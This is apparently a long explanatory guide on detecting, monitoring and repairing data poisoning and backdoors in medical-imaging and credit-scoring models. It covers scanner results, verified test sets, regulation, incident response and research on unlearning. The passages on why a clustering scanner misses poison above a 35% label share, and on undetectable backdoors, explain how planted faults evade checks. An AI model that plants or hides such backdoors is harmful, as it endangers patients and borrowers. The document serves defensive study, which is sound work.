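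The CIFAR-10 results show the risk of trusting one good test. With 10% of the photographs poisoned, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, and clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs. Spectral analysis ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

Clustering probably failed because of a built-in limit. Any method that always splits images in two will find a smaller cluster even in clean data, so Tamang's scanner ignores a cluster that makes up more than 35% of its label. In general:

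poisoned share of the label = poisoned images / (images that already had the label + poisoned images)

At 10% poisoning, 471 of the 1,685 X-rays labelled "normal" were poisoned (28%). In CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 10,000 images with the chosen label were poisoned (50%). Tamang did not check whether the hidden clusters matched the poisoned images, and has no explanation for why spectral analysis failed.

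This limit could matter for rare diseases. Suppose a hospital has 500 scans labelled "cancer" and an attacker adds the mark and the label "cancer" to 300 healthy ones. The poisoned scans would make up 37.5% of that label, so the scanner might miss them all. In the opposite attack, which hides cancers among scans labelled "clear", the poisoned share could be very small. Abtahi's 250 images in a million would be about 0.025% of the "clear" label, roughly 1/150 of the smallest share Tamang tested. With a share that small, the scanner might split the images by some other difference, such as the type of X-ray machine.

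The number of false alarms also varied between runs, without explanation. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, clustering flagged no images in three runs but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 in the other two. If a hospital's poisoning check flagged 3% of 100,000 clean scans, radiologists would have to recheck 3,000. If the set also contained 250 poisoned scans and the check caught them all, only about one in 13 flagged scans would be poisoned.

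A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the data has not been poisoned. It makes a simple, visible mark less likely, at least when the share of poisoned data is similar to the shares Tamang tested. Tamang did not test attacks designed to evade scanners. Mislabelled tumours with no mark may not form a separate cluster for the scanner to find. This kind of scanner also needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model rarely has.

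### A test set that the attacker could not reach

A small test set with independently verified outcomes can be more useful than a huge one drawn from the same records as the training data. For a cancer model, the labels should come from biopsy reports or a cancer registry, and someone outside the development team should match them to the scans. A lender can check its recorded defaults against actual payments.

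The number of verified cancers in each group matters more than the total number of scans. Suppose a hospital wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity is 80% or less. The table shows how many cancers a model may miss and still pass, and how often models of different quality would pass.

| Verified cancers in the group | Misses allowed | True sensitivity 90% | True sensitivity 80% | True sensitivity 60% |
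|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 62% pass | 4.8% pass | About 3 in a million pass |
| 100 | 13 | 88% pass | 4.7% pass | Practically none pass |

Fifty cancers are more than enough to detect the poisoned model from the screening example, whose sensitivity fell to 60% in one group. But a sound model would fail a test on 50 cancers 38% of the time, so a larger sample is needed. The affected group had 30 cancers a year, so collecting 100 would take that programme more than three years. Pooling verified cases with other hospitals would be faster.

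Testing more groups makes a sound model more likely to fail by chance. If a hospital tests ten groups with 100 cancers each, a sound model passes all ten only 27% of the time. The hospital could retest each failed group on fresh cases, which would raise the sound model's chance of passing to about 86%. With retesting, a model with 80% sensitivity in one group would pass about 9% of the time, and one with 60% would almost never pass.

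Lenders have a harder problem, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of them. Suppose the lender approves 200 self-employed applicants to whom the model gives a 12% risk of default. About 24 will default if the model is right, but only about eight if the true risk is 4%, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

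With a 60% loss on each default, the lender should expect to lose $48,000 if the applicants are good risks and $144,000 if the model is right, before counting the interest it earns. Either loss is much smaller than the $1.6 million in profit lost to wrongful refusals in the earlier example. But the check is slow because the lender has to wait for loans to go bad, and some borrowers may take on debts they cannot repay. A lender could reduce this harm by choosing applicants just above the cutoff and making smaller loans.

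### A second model

If checks of the training data and tests on verified cases both miss a problem, comparing the model with one trained on different data may reveal it. The lender trains a second model of the same type on records from another source, runs both models on the same applicants and looks at where they disagree.

Suppose they disagree about 3% of 9,500 salaried applicants and 60% of 500 self-employed ones. That makes 585 disagreements among 10,000 people, or 5.9% overall, which might seem unremarkable. Separate rates for each group would show that disagreement is far more common for self-employed applicants.

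Comparing models trained on data from two sources doesn't require true outcomes, so it can include applicants a lender would refuse. But the comparison can't identify which model is wrong, and the models may agree only because both were trained on data from the same credit bureau. They can also disagree because the two sources have different customers, even if neither dataset is poisoned. A sensible lender would use the disagreements to choose which records to verify by hand.

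### Limits on use

Before relying on a model, a hospital can run it silently, recording its answers without showing them to doctors. This tests the connection to live records as well as the model. In the QRISK2 case, a trial could have compared the automatic scores with ones that doctors calculated by hand. If about 4% of a practice's scores were wrong, a sample of 75 patients would have had a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score.

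The hospital can also limit the harm from errors it has not found. For a warfarin model, it might require a pharmacist to approve any dose above 60 mg a week. This rule would stop the 72 mg dose in the earlier example. It would not catch a 50 mg recommendation for someone who needs 30 mg, and some patients who need a high dose would wait longer.

All these checks apply to each retrained version as well as the first.

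### What to ask a vendor

A buyer that cannot inspect a vendor's training data can still ask for evidence about it, and the contract is the best place to do so. A useful list would include:

- every source of training data, with its share of each important group
- signed versions of the data, and a log of who could change them
- results by group on cases the buyer has verified and never shared
- notice of each retraining, and a copy of the previous version

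The buyer should give most weight to the test on its own verified cases, because that test does not depend on the vendor's honesty. A certificate or promise that the model is "secure against poisoning" is of very little use to the buyer unless it includes the attacks tested, the number of bad records and the results.

A dishonest vendor could still plant one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. An independent party could repeat the training with random numbers that the buyer has chosen, which would defeat backdoors that depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training. But retraining a large model is expensive, and few vendors would agree to it.

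### US bank guidance

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that had shaped banks' practice since 2011. The replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), covers ordinary credit-scoring models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends several of the checks described above. It encourages banks to examine data quality, test models on data from other periods, compare predictions with real outcomes and compare one model with another. Its sections on developing, validating and monitoring models do not mention deliberate corruption. It acknowledges that banks may not get a vendor's code or data, and recommends that they understand the vendor's development data and keep checking the results.

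None of this is compulsory. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead examiners to criticise a bank. Regulators can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

Under the old guidance, regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year, get development evidence from vendors and plan for a vendor's failure, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no review schedule and includes fewer expectations about vendors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). This flexibility may spare banks some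 pointless paperwork, but a yearly review would be a natural time to look for poisoning.

The OCC lists "data poisoning issues" among the challenges of more advanced AI in a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC (2026) later gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents, including those that make credit decisions. The framework has sections on data governance, cybersecurity and testing, but their contents are illustrations to help examiners use their judgement.

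Smaller banks may hear more about AI from state regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk levels for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### FDA guidance and NIST

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic products before they reach the market. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit. The draft lists data poisoning as a threat and cites medical diagnosis as an area where false data could do harm. It recommends general security tests, such as feeding the software malformed inputs and hiring people to try to break in, but no specific test for poisoned training data.

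More helpfully, the FDA's draft guidance also recommends that developers explain where their data came from, keep training and test data separate, and report performance by patient group. The draft is only a proposal, so a developer should check for a final version before preparing a submission, though even final FDA guidance is normally a recommendation.

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must plan how to find and fix security weaknesses and give the FDA a list of the software components. They do not have to list the sources of their training data, even though corrupted data, like corrupted code, can change a diagnosis. The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity, finalised in June 2025, recommends ways to meet these duties.

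NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2025 report describes poisoning attacks and possible defences in detail, and its broader AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security. Tamang's scanner produces a report in the framework's format, but a hospital could have such a report even if the scanner missed every poisoned image.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the only binding rule in this comparison that names data poisoning. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*) and AI-enabled medical devices (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*).

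Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them, to look for harmful biases, and to make the data as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. It does not mention poisoning, but a developer that kept good provenance records and checked results by group would have much of what it needs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy and cybersecurity. It requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning "where appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 15*). It doesn't prescribe a test, so a developer could choose a scanner, partition voting, a verified test set or something weaker.

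Neither article applies to these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as such a change. If it does not, a lender could launch a credit model in November 2027 and retrain it on new data for years without having to meet Article 15.

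The European Union's amendment also makes it easier to produce results by group. Checking whether a model works poorly for patients of one ethnic origin requires sensitive personal data. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this to organisations that use the systems, so a hospital or bank could run the check itself where strictly necessary.

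The following table compares the rules.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Names data poisoning? | Requires a specific test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | No | Not in its sections on development, validation or monitoring | No |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| US device law, section 524B | Yes | No | No |
| NIST report on attacks, 2025 | No | Yes | No |
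| EU AI Act, Article 10 | From 2027 or 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From 2027 or 2028 | Yes | No |

European standards bodies may eventually supply the missing detail. A high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard counts as meeting the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Until they finish the others, each developer has to decide which checks for poisoning are appropriate and defend that choice if a regulator asks.

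## What to check in use, and how to withdraw and repair a model

A developer can retrain a sound model on corrupted data a month after launch, which would make the evidence in its assurance case out of date. Checks on a model in use have to establish whether refused applicants would have repaid and which scans marked "clear" contained a cancer, because everyday records don't include this information.

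### Lending to people the model would refuse

A lender can recover some of the missing repayment outcomes by approving a random sample of refused applicants. Before launch, it can draw this sample from a group it already suspects was targeted. Once the model is in use, the lender does not know which group an attacker may have chosen, so it has to decide how widely to spread the sample across groups.

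Suppose a model refuses 5,000 applicants a year, a fifth of them self-employed. It estimates an average default risk of 12% for the self-employed and 22% for the rest. The true risk for the self-employed is 4%, but false records raised the model's estimate. The lender approves 400 of the refused applicants for loans of $10,000 each.

| | 400 loans spread over all refusals | 400 loans to the self-employed |
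|---|---|---|
| Self-employed borrowers in the sample | 80 | 400 |
| Their expected defaults if the model is right | 9.6 | 48 |
| Their expected defaults at the true risk | 3.2 | 16 |
| Chance of exposing the error | About 60% | Practically certain |
| Losses on all 400 loans if the model is right | $480,000 | $288,000 |

The 60% figure assumes that the lender investigates if three or fewer of the 80 default, which would happen only 1% of the time if the model were right. Counting defaults across the whole spread sample would not help, because the lender would expect 80 defaults if the model were right and about 74 if it were wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce.

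Interest would recover most of the losses. An average loan brings in about $1,040 before defaults (the $800 profit plus $240 to cover expected losses), or $416,000 for 400 loans. The spread sample would therefore cost about $64,000 after interest if the model were right.

The loans also provide training data for the next model. A lender with records of 1,000 self-employed borrowers, 120 of whom defaulted, had no new data to change its 12% estimate of the default rate. Adding 400 loans with 16 defaults lowers the estimate to 136/1,400, or 9.7%, just below the lender's 10% cutoff. The focused sample would take one year to add these loans, and the spread sample would take five.

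The ethical problem, as with a sample taken before launch, is that some borrowers will take on debts they cannot repay. To limit the harm, the lender could make smaller loans and promise not to add default charges. The draw also treats similar applicants differently, though refusing all of them because of a faulty model is hardly fairer.

The law limits who can be in the sample. US mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A lender should therefore sample only applicants who can afford the payments and whom it refused because of their score. It must not favour a protected group in the draw, and it must still give applicants it does not select the true reasons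 for their refusal.

### Second readings of clear scans

A clinic can send a random sample of scans that the model labelled clear to a radiologist who does not know the model's answer. This is easier to defend than random lending because the people in the sample get extra care. The main harms are false alarms and treatment of tumours that would never have caused trouble. A US hospital can normally run these checks as quality control without asking each patient, but it may need ethics approval if the work counts as research. It must be ready to recall anyone whose scan turns out to show a tumour.

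Missed cancers are so rare that a clinic learns little from a small sample. If the affected group in the screening programme has 5,000 people and 30 cancers, the poisoned model clears about 4,730 of them, including 12 with cancer. Even a perfect second reader who checked 400 of those scans would find only one missed cancer on average, compared with 0.25 if the model were sound. If the clinic drew the 400 scans from the whole programme, the averages would be 0.33 and 0.25, so the sample would hardly help to tell the two models apart.

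A second model can help the clinic choose which scans to reread. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It would flag about 250 of the 4,730 cleared scans, including about 11 of the 12 missed cancers. The clinic should still reread a few scans at random, because two models trained on the same false records may make the same mistakes.

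### MEDLEY

*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes a more elaborate use of disagreement. MEDLEY shows doctors the answers of many models side by side instead of merging them into one. In a demonstration, more than 30 language models diagnosed 12 invented cases. MEDLEY separated diagnoses given by at least 30% of the models from less common ones, and kept even those given by fewer than 10%. Agreement ranged from 48% for a case of dementia with Lewy bodies to 95% for cases of Behçet's disease and sarcoidosis. The designers call MEDLEY "not yet a validated clinical tool".

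Abtahi later suggested using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. A radiology department would run the current version of its model alongside the two previous versions and models from other vendors. It would first record how often the models normally disagree, then look for a rise in disagreement concentrated in one patient group, one period or one type of decision. If the vendors' current models agree with each other but not with older versions, medical practice may have changed. If one vendor's model disagrees with all the others, that model is suspect.

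This use of MEDLEY has not been validated, as Abtahi's paper states. The amount of computing it needs, the number of alerts and the rate of false alarms are unknown.

In the screening example, counting disagreements would probably not be enough to detect poisoning. Abtahi notes that expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases. If the models normally disagreed on 4% of the group's 5,000 scans, they would produce 200 disagreements a year, with a standard deviation of about 14. Poisoning would add only about eight, which is within the normal variation. The clinic would learn much more by having a radiologist read the disputed scans.

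Using MEDLEY as an alarm also conflicts with its original purpose. In one of its designers' examples, only a model trained on regional data recognises familial Mediterranean fever, and MEDLEY keeps that answer because it may be right. A rule that treats a model as suspect for disagreeing with the others would cast doubt on the most useful model there.

### Monitoring each group

A hospital that follows up missed cancers can track the model's sensitivity in each group each month. But checking 20 groups every month means 240 comparisons a year, and some will look bad by chance. If the hospital investigates every result that a sound model would produce less than 5% of the time, it could average up to 12 false alarms a year.

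The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons:

threshold for each comparison = 0.05 / 240 ≈ 0.0002

This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%, but real faults take longer to detect. The table shows roughly how long the hospital would take to notice the poisoning in the affected group, where the model misses 40% of cancers instead of 10%. These times assume that the hospital learns of each miss immediately.

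| Threshold | False alarms a year, at most | Time to notice | Extra missed cancers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 3 months | 2 |
| 1 in 240 | 1 | 6 months | 4 or 5 |
| 1 in 4,800 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 9 months | 7 |

The hospital can use two thresholds. At 5%, it could send disputed scans from that group for a second reading, which is cheap and harmless. At 1 in 240, it could stop relying on the model for that group while it investigates.

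A lender can monitor approval rates without waiting to see whether borrowers repay. If 42 self-employed people apply in a month and the lender normally approves 60% of them, it should approve about 25. Approving none would be an obvious warning. A smaller fall would be harder to interpret, because a recession might have made these applicants riskier. Approving some applicants at random and tracking whether they repay could help show whether the risk had really changed.

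### Controlling each update

Staff should quarantine new data before training any model on them. During that time, they can confirm who sent the data, compare a sample with the original documents and look for sudden changes in a group's outcomes. If a label merely repeats the model's own answer, they can replace it with a biopsy result or payment record.

The developer should then run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of verified cases, which nobody involved in training can see or change. Comparing the results case by case is more sensitive than comparing two separate percentages. Suppose the old version finds 27 of 30 cancers in the affected group and the new one finds 18, with nine cancers going from found to missed and none going the other way. If the two versions were equally good, all nine changes would be for the worse only once in 512 (2⁹) times, so the drop is very unlikely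 to be chance.

A hospital should compare each version of a model with the original as well as with the previous version, because small losses can add up. If it updates the model monthly and accepts a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity each time, an attacker who adds a few false records at a time could cut sensitivity by 12 points in a year.

Someone outside the development team should approve each update. The organisation should keep every old version and a record of when each was in use, because it will need both if something goes wrong.

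### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, a significant change to a medical device can require a new application to the FDA, which would make frequent retraining slow. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by describing future updates. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the updates the plan covers then need no new application.

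The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training data, set pass marks in advance, and compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not release the update. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release.

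FDA (2025) issued the current version under the same title in August 2025. It is final but still consists of recommendations. The idea is spreading to other countries. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt such plans. Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use it, including how to monitor them after release.

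These plans encourage several checks that could catch poisoning, but Abtahi points out that the FDA's approach focuses on declining performance rather than deliberate attacks. Under a plan, a poisoned update that passes the manufacturer's own tests can also reach every hospital that uses the product without an FDA review that might have stopped it.

### Responding to suspected poisoning

Once staff have good reason to suspect poisoning, the order in which they act matters:

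1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the model, its training data, the access logs and recent decisions before anyone repairs anything, and sign the copies. Retraining over the old files could destroy the only proof of who changed what.
2. **Switch to a safe fallback.** Radiologists can read scans without the model, and loan officers can review applications from the affected group. The organisation should choose and rehearse this fallback before launch.
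3. **Restore a known clean version.** Go back to a version from before the false records arrived, and test it again before use.
4. **Trace the data.** Find the false records, their source and every other model that learned from them.
5. **Identify the people affected.** Rerun past cases through the clean version and list the decisions that change.
6. **Notify them.** Explain what happened, what it may mean for them and what to do next.
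7. **Correct the decisions.** Recall patients, reconsider applications and repair the records that other organisations use.

The later steps can overlap. A hospital that already knows of a patient with a missed tumour should call the patient at once instead of waiting for step 6.

Restoring a clean version is difficult if nobody knows when the poisoning began. A hospital with 16 monthly versions could find the first faulty one in four tests by running its fixed cases on a version in the middle, then repeating this with whichever half must contain the first faulty version. This works only if every later version also has the fault and the fixed cases reveal it, so an old version with an undiscovered backdoor would look clean.

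One case known to be affected by poisoning may be enough to start tracing the poisoned training records. Influence functions estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular output. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that alters an affected test image and looks for training records whose estimated influence falls sharply. Poisoned records tend to show this drop, but clean ones don't show it consistently. Retraining without the suspect records removed the effects of three kinds of attack on image models.

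Step 5 is a look-back review, in which radiologists reread the scans on which the clean and poisoned versions disagree. The screening programme reads 75,000 scans in 18 months, so if the versions disagree on 1% of them, there are 750 to reread. These should include most of the 13 or 14 cancers missed because of the poisoning. The radiologists should start with the scans that the clean version scores highest.

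A lender can rerun old applications in the same way if it still has them. US lenders must generally keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. If a fault lasted longer than that, the lender may be unable to find some of the people it wrongly refused, so it should suspend routine deletion as soon as it suspects poisoning. Fear that disclosure will bring legal claims is another reason to agree on the notification rules before an incident.

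### Why deleting the bad records is not enough

Deleting a false record does not change a model already trained on it. In the dosing example with five patients, one false record flattened the fitted line. If the hospital deleted that record, its software would still recommend a dose of 2 for everyone until someone refitted the line.

Retraining from scratch repairs the model if investigators have found every false record. If they have missed some, the result depends on the kind of attack. The electrician's lender had 80 false defaults among 1,000 records. Correcting 64 of them would cut her estimated risk from 12% to 5.6%, low enough for her to get the loan. A backdoor is harder to remove by correcting only some of the false records, because the accurate data contain almost nothing to offset those that remain.

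In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a model by altering 500 of its 50,000 training photographs, then retrained it without the altered photographs they had identified. Retraining brought no improvement when they had identified less than 80% of them. When they instead swapped labels between cats and dogs, accuracy improved steadily as they removed more of the false labels. Retraining also did little to remove a backdoor from a model that detects cancer in lymph node images until they had identified most of the altered images.

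An investigator who cannot find every false record may do better to discard everything from the suspect source. This also removes genuine records, so the organisation must check that enough records remain for small groups.

### Whether unlearning removes poisoning

Retraining a large model is expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid that expense by adjusting the trained model to cancel the effect of chosen records. Researchers developed many of them to help companies comply with requests to delete personal data.

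*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining from scratch. In one image test, indiscriminate poisoning had lowered accuracy to between 70% and 82%, depending on the amount of poison. Retraining restored it to 89%. Continued training on clean data restored it to about 87%, but usually failed against targeted attacks. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to do worse on the poisoned records, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

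Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned records are hard to remove, supported by tests on simpler models. Poisoned records move a model's weights further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more work. They also tend to move the weights in a direction that training on clean data barely affects, so more of that training does not reverse the change.

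Unlearning sometimes works even when investigators have found few of the bad records. Goel and colleagues tested a method that shrinks the weights most closely associated with known bad records. It removed the backdoor after they had identified only 10% of the altered photographs, but lowered accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points. It did nothing to correct the effect of the swapped labels, probably because that effect was spread over many weights. An improved version in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

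A repair can also replace one fault with another. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that gradient ascent makes the attacker's chosen answer less likely, which makes every other answer more likely. The trigger may then produce a different wrong answer. In a cancer model with only two answers, the trigger might stop hiding tumours and start causing false alarms in healthy people, which a test that counts only missed tumours would not detect.

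Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This improved results on several text datasets, but it requires knowing or reconstructing the trigger and does not guarantee that the poisoned records no longer affect the model.

For hospitals that cannot get a vendor's training data, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose making the fault worse on purpose, using a small set of similar false examples, and then moving the weights in the opposite direction:

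repaired weights = faulty weights − k × (worsened weights − faulty weights)

The number k controls the size of the correction. The method depends on someone guessing the type of corruption well enough to make similar examples.

*MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varies greatly with the type of attack and its setting, even when the developer knows which records are bad. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing unlearning methods as deteriorating rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data. On this evidence, a bank or hospital should retrain on data it trusts and treat unlearning as a temporary measure at most. A model changed by unlearning should pass the same tests as any other update, including tests for new errors.

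### Correcting a loan decision and a missed diagnosis

A lender can undo much of the harm from a wrongful refusal if it acts quickly. It can reassess the electrician's original application with a clean model, offer to replace the more expensive loan she took instead, and refund the extra $1,200 she paid. It should assess her circumstances as they were when she applied, because the refusal may have damaged her finances since then. Money is less adequate compensation if she lost a house purchase or months of work.

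A hospital cannot undo the delay in treating a patient's tumour, but it can arrange urgent tests and treatment, compensate the patient for the harm and provide the evidence needed for a claim. Speed matters more in diagnosis than in lending, because a patient recalled after six months may still have treatment options that will be gone after 18 months.

| | Wrongly refused loan | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
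| First action | Reassess the original application | Recall the patient for urgent tests |
| Whom to contact first | People about to lose a home or business | People whose scans look most suspicious |
| What the organisation can restore | The loan and the extra interest | Access to treatment, but not the lost time |
| Records to correct | The refusal, and any reported default it caused | The scan reading, and its label in the training data |

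Both organisations also need to help people affected by the opposite error. The 600 borrowers whose risk the lender underestimated may need easier repayment terms. Patients who had false alarms need a clear statement that they do not have cancer, and some may need treatment for complications from a biopsy.
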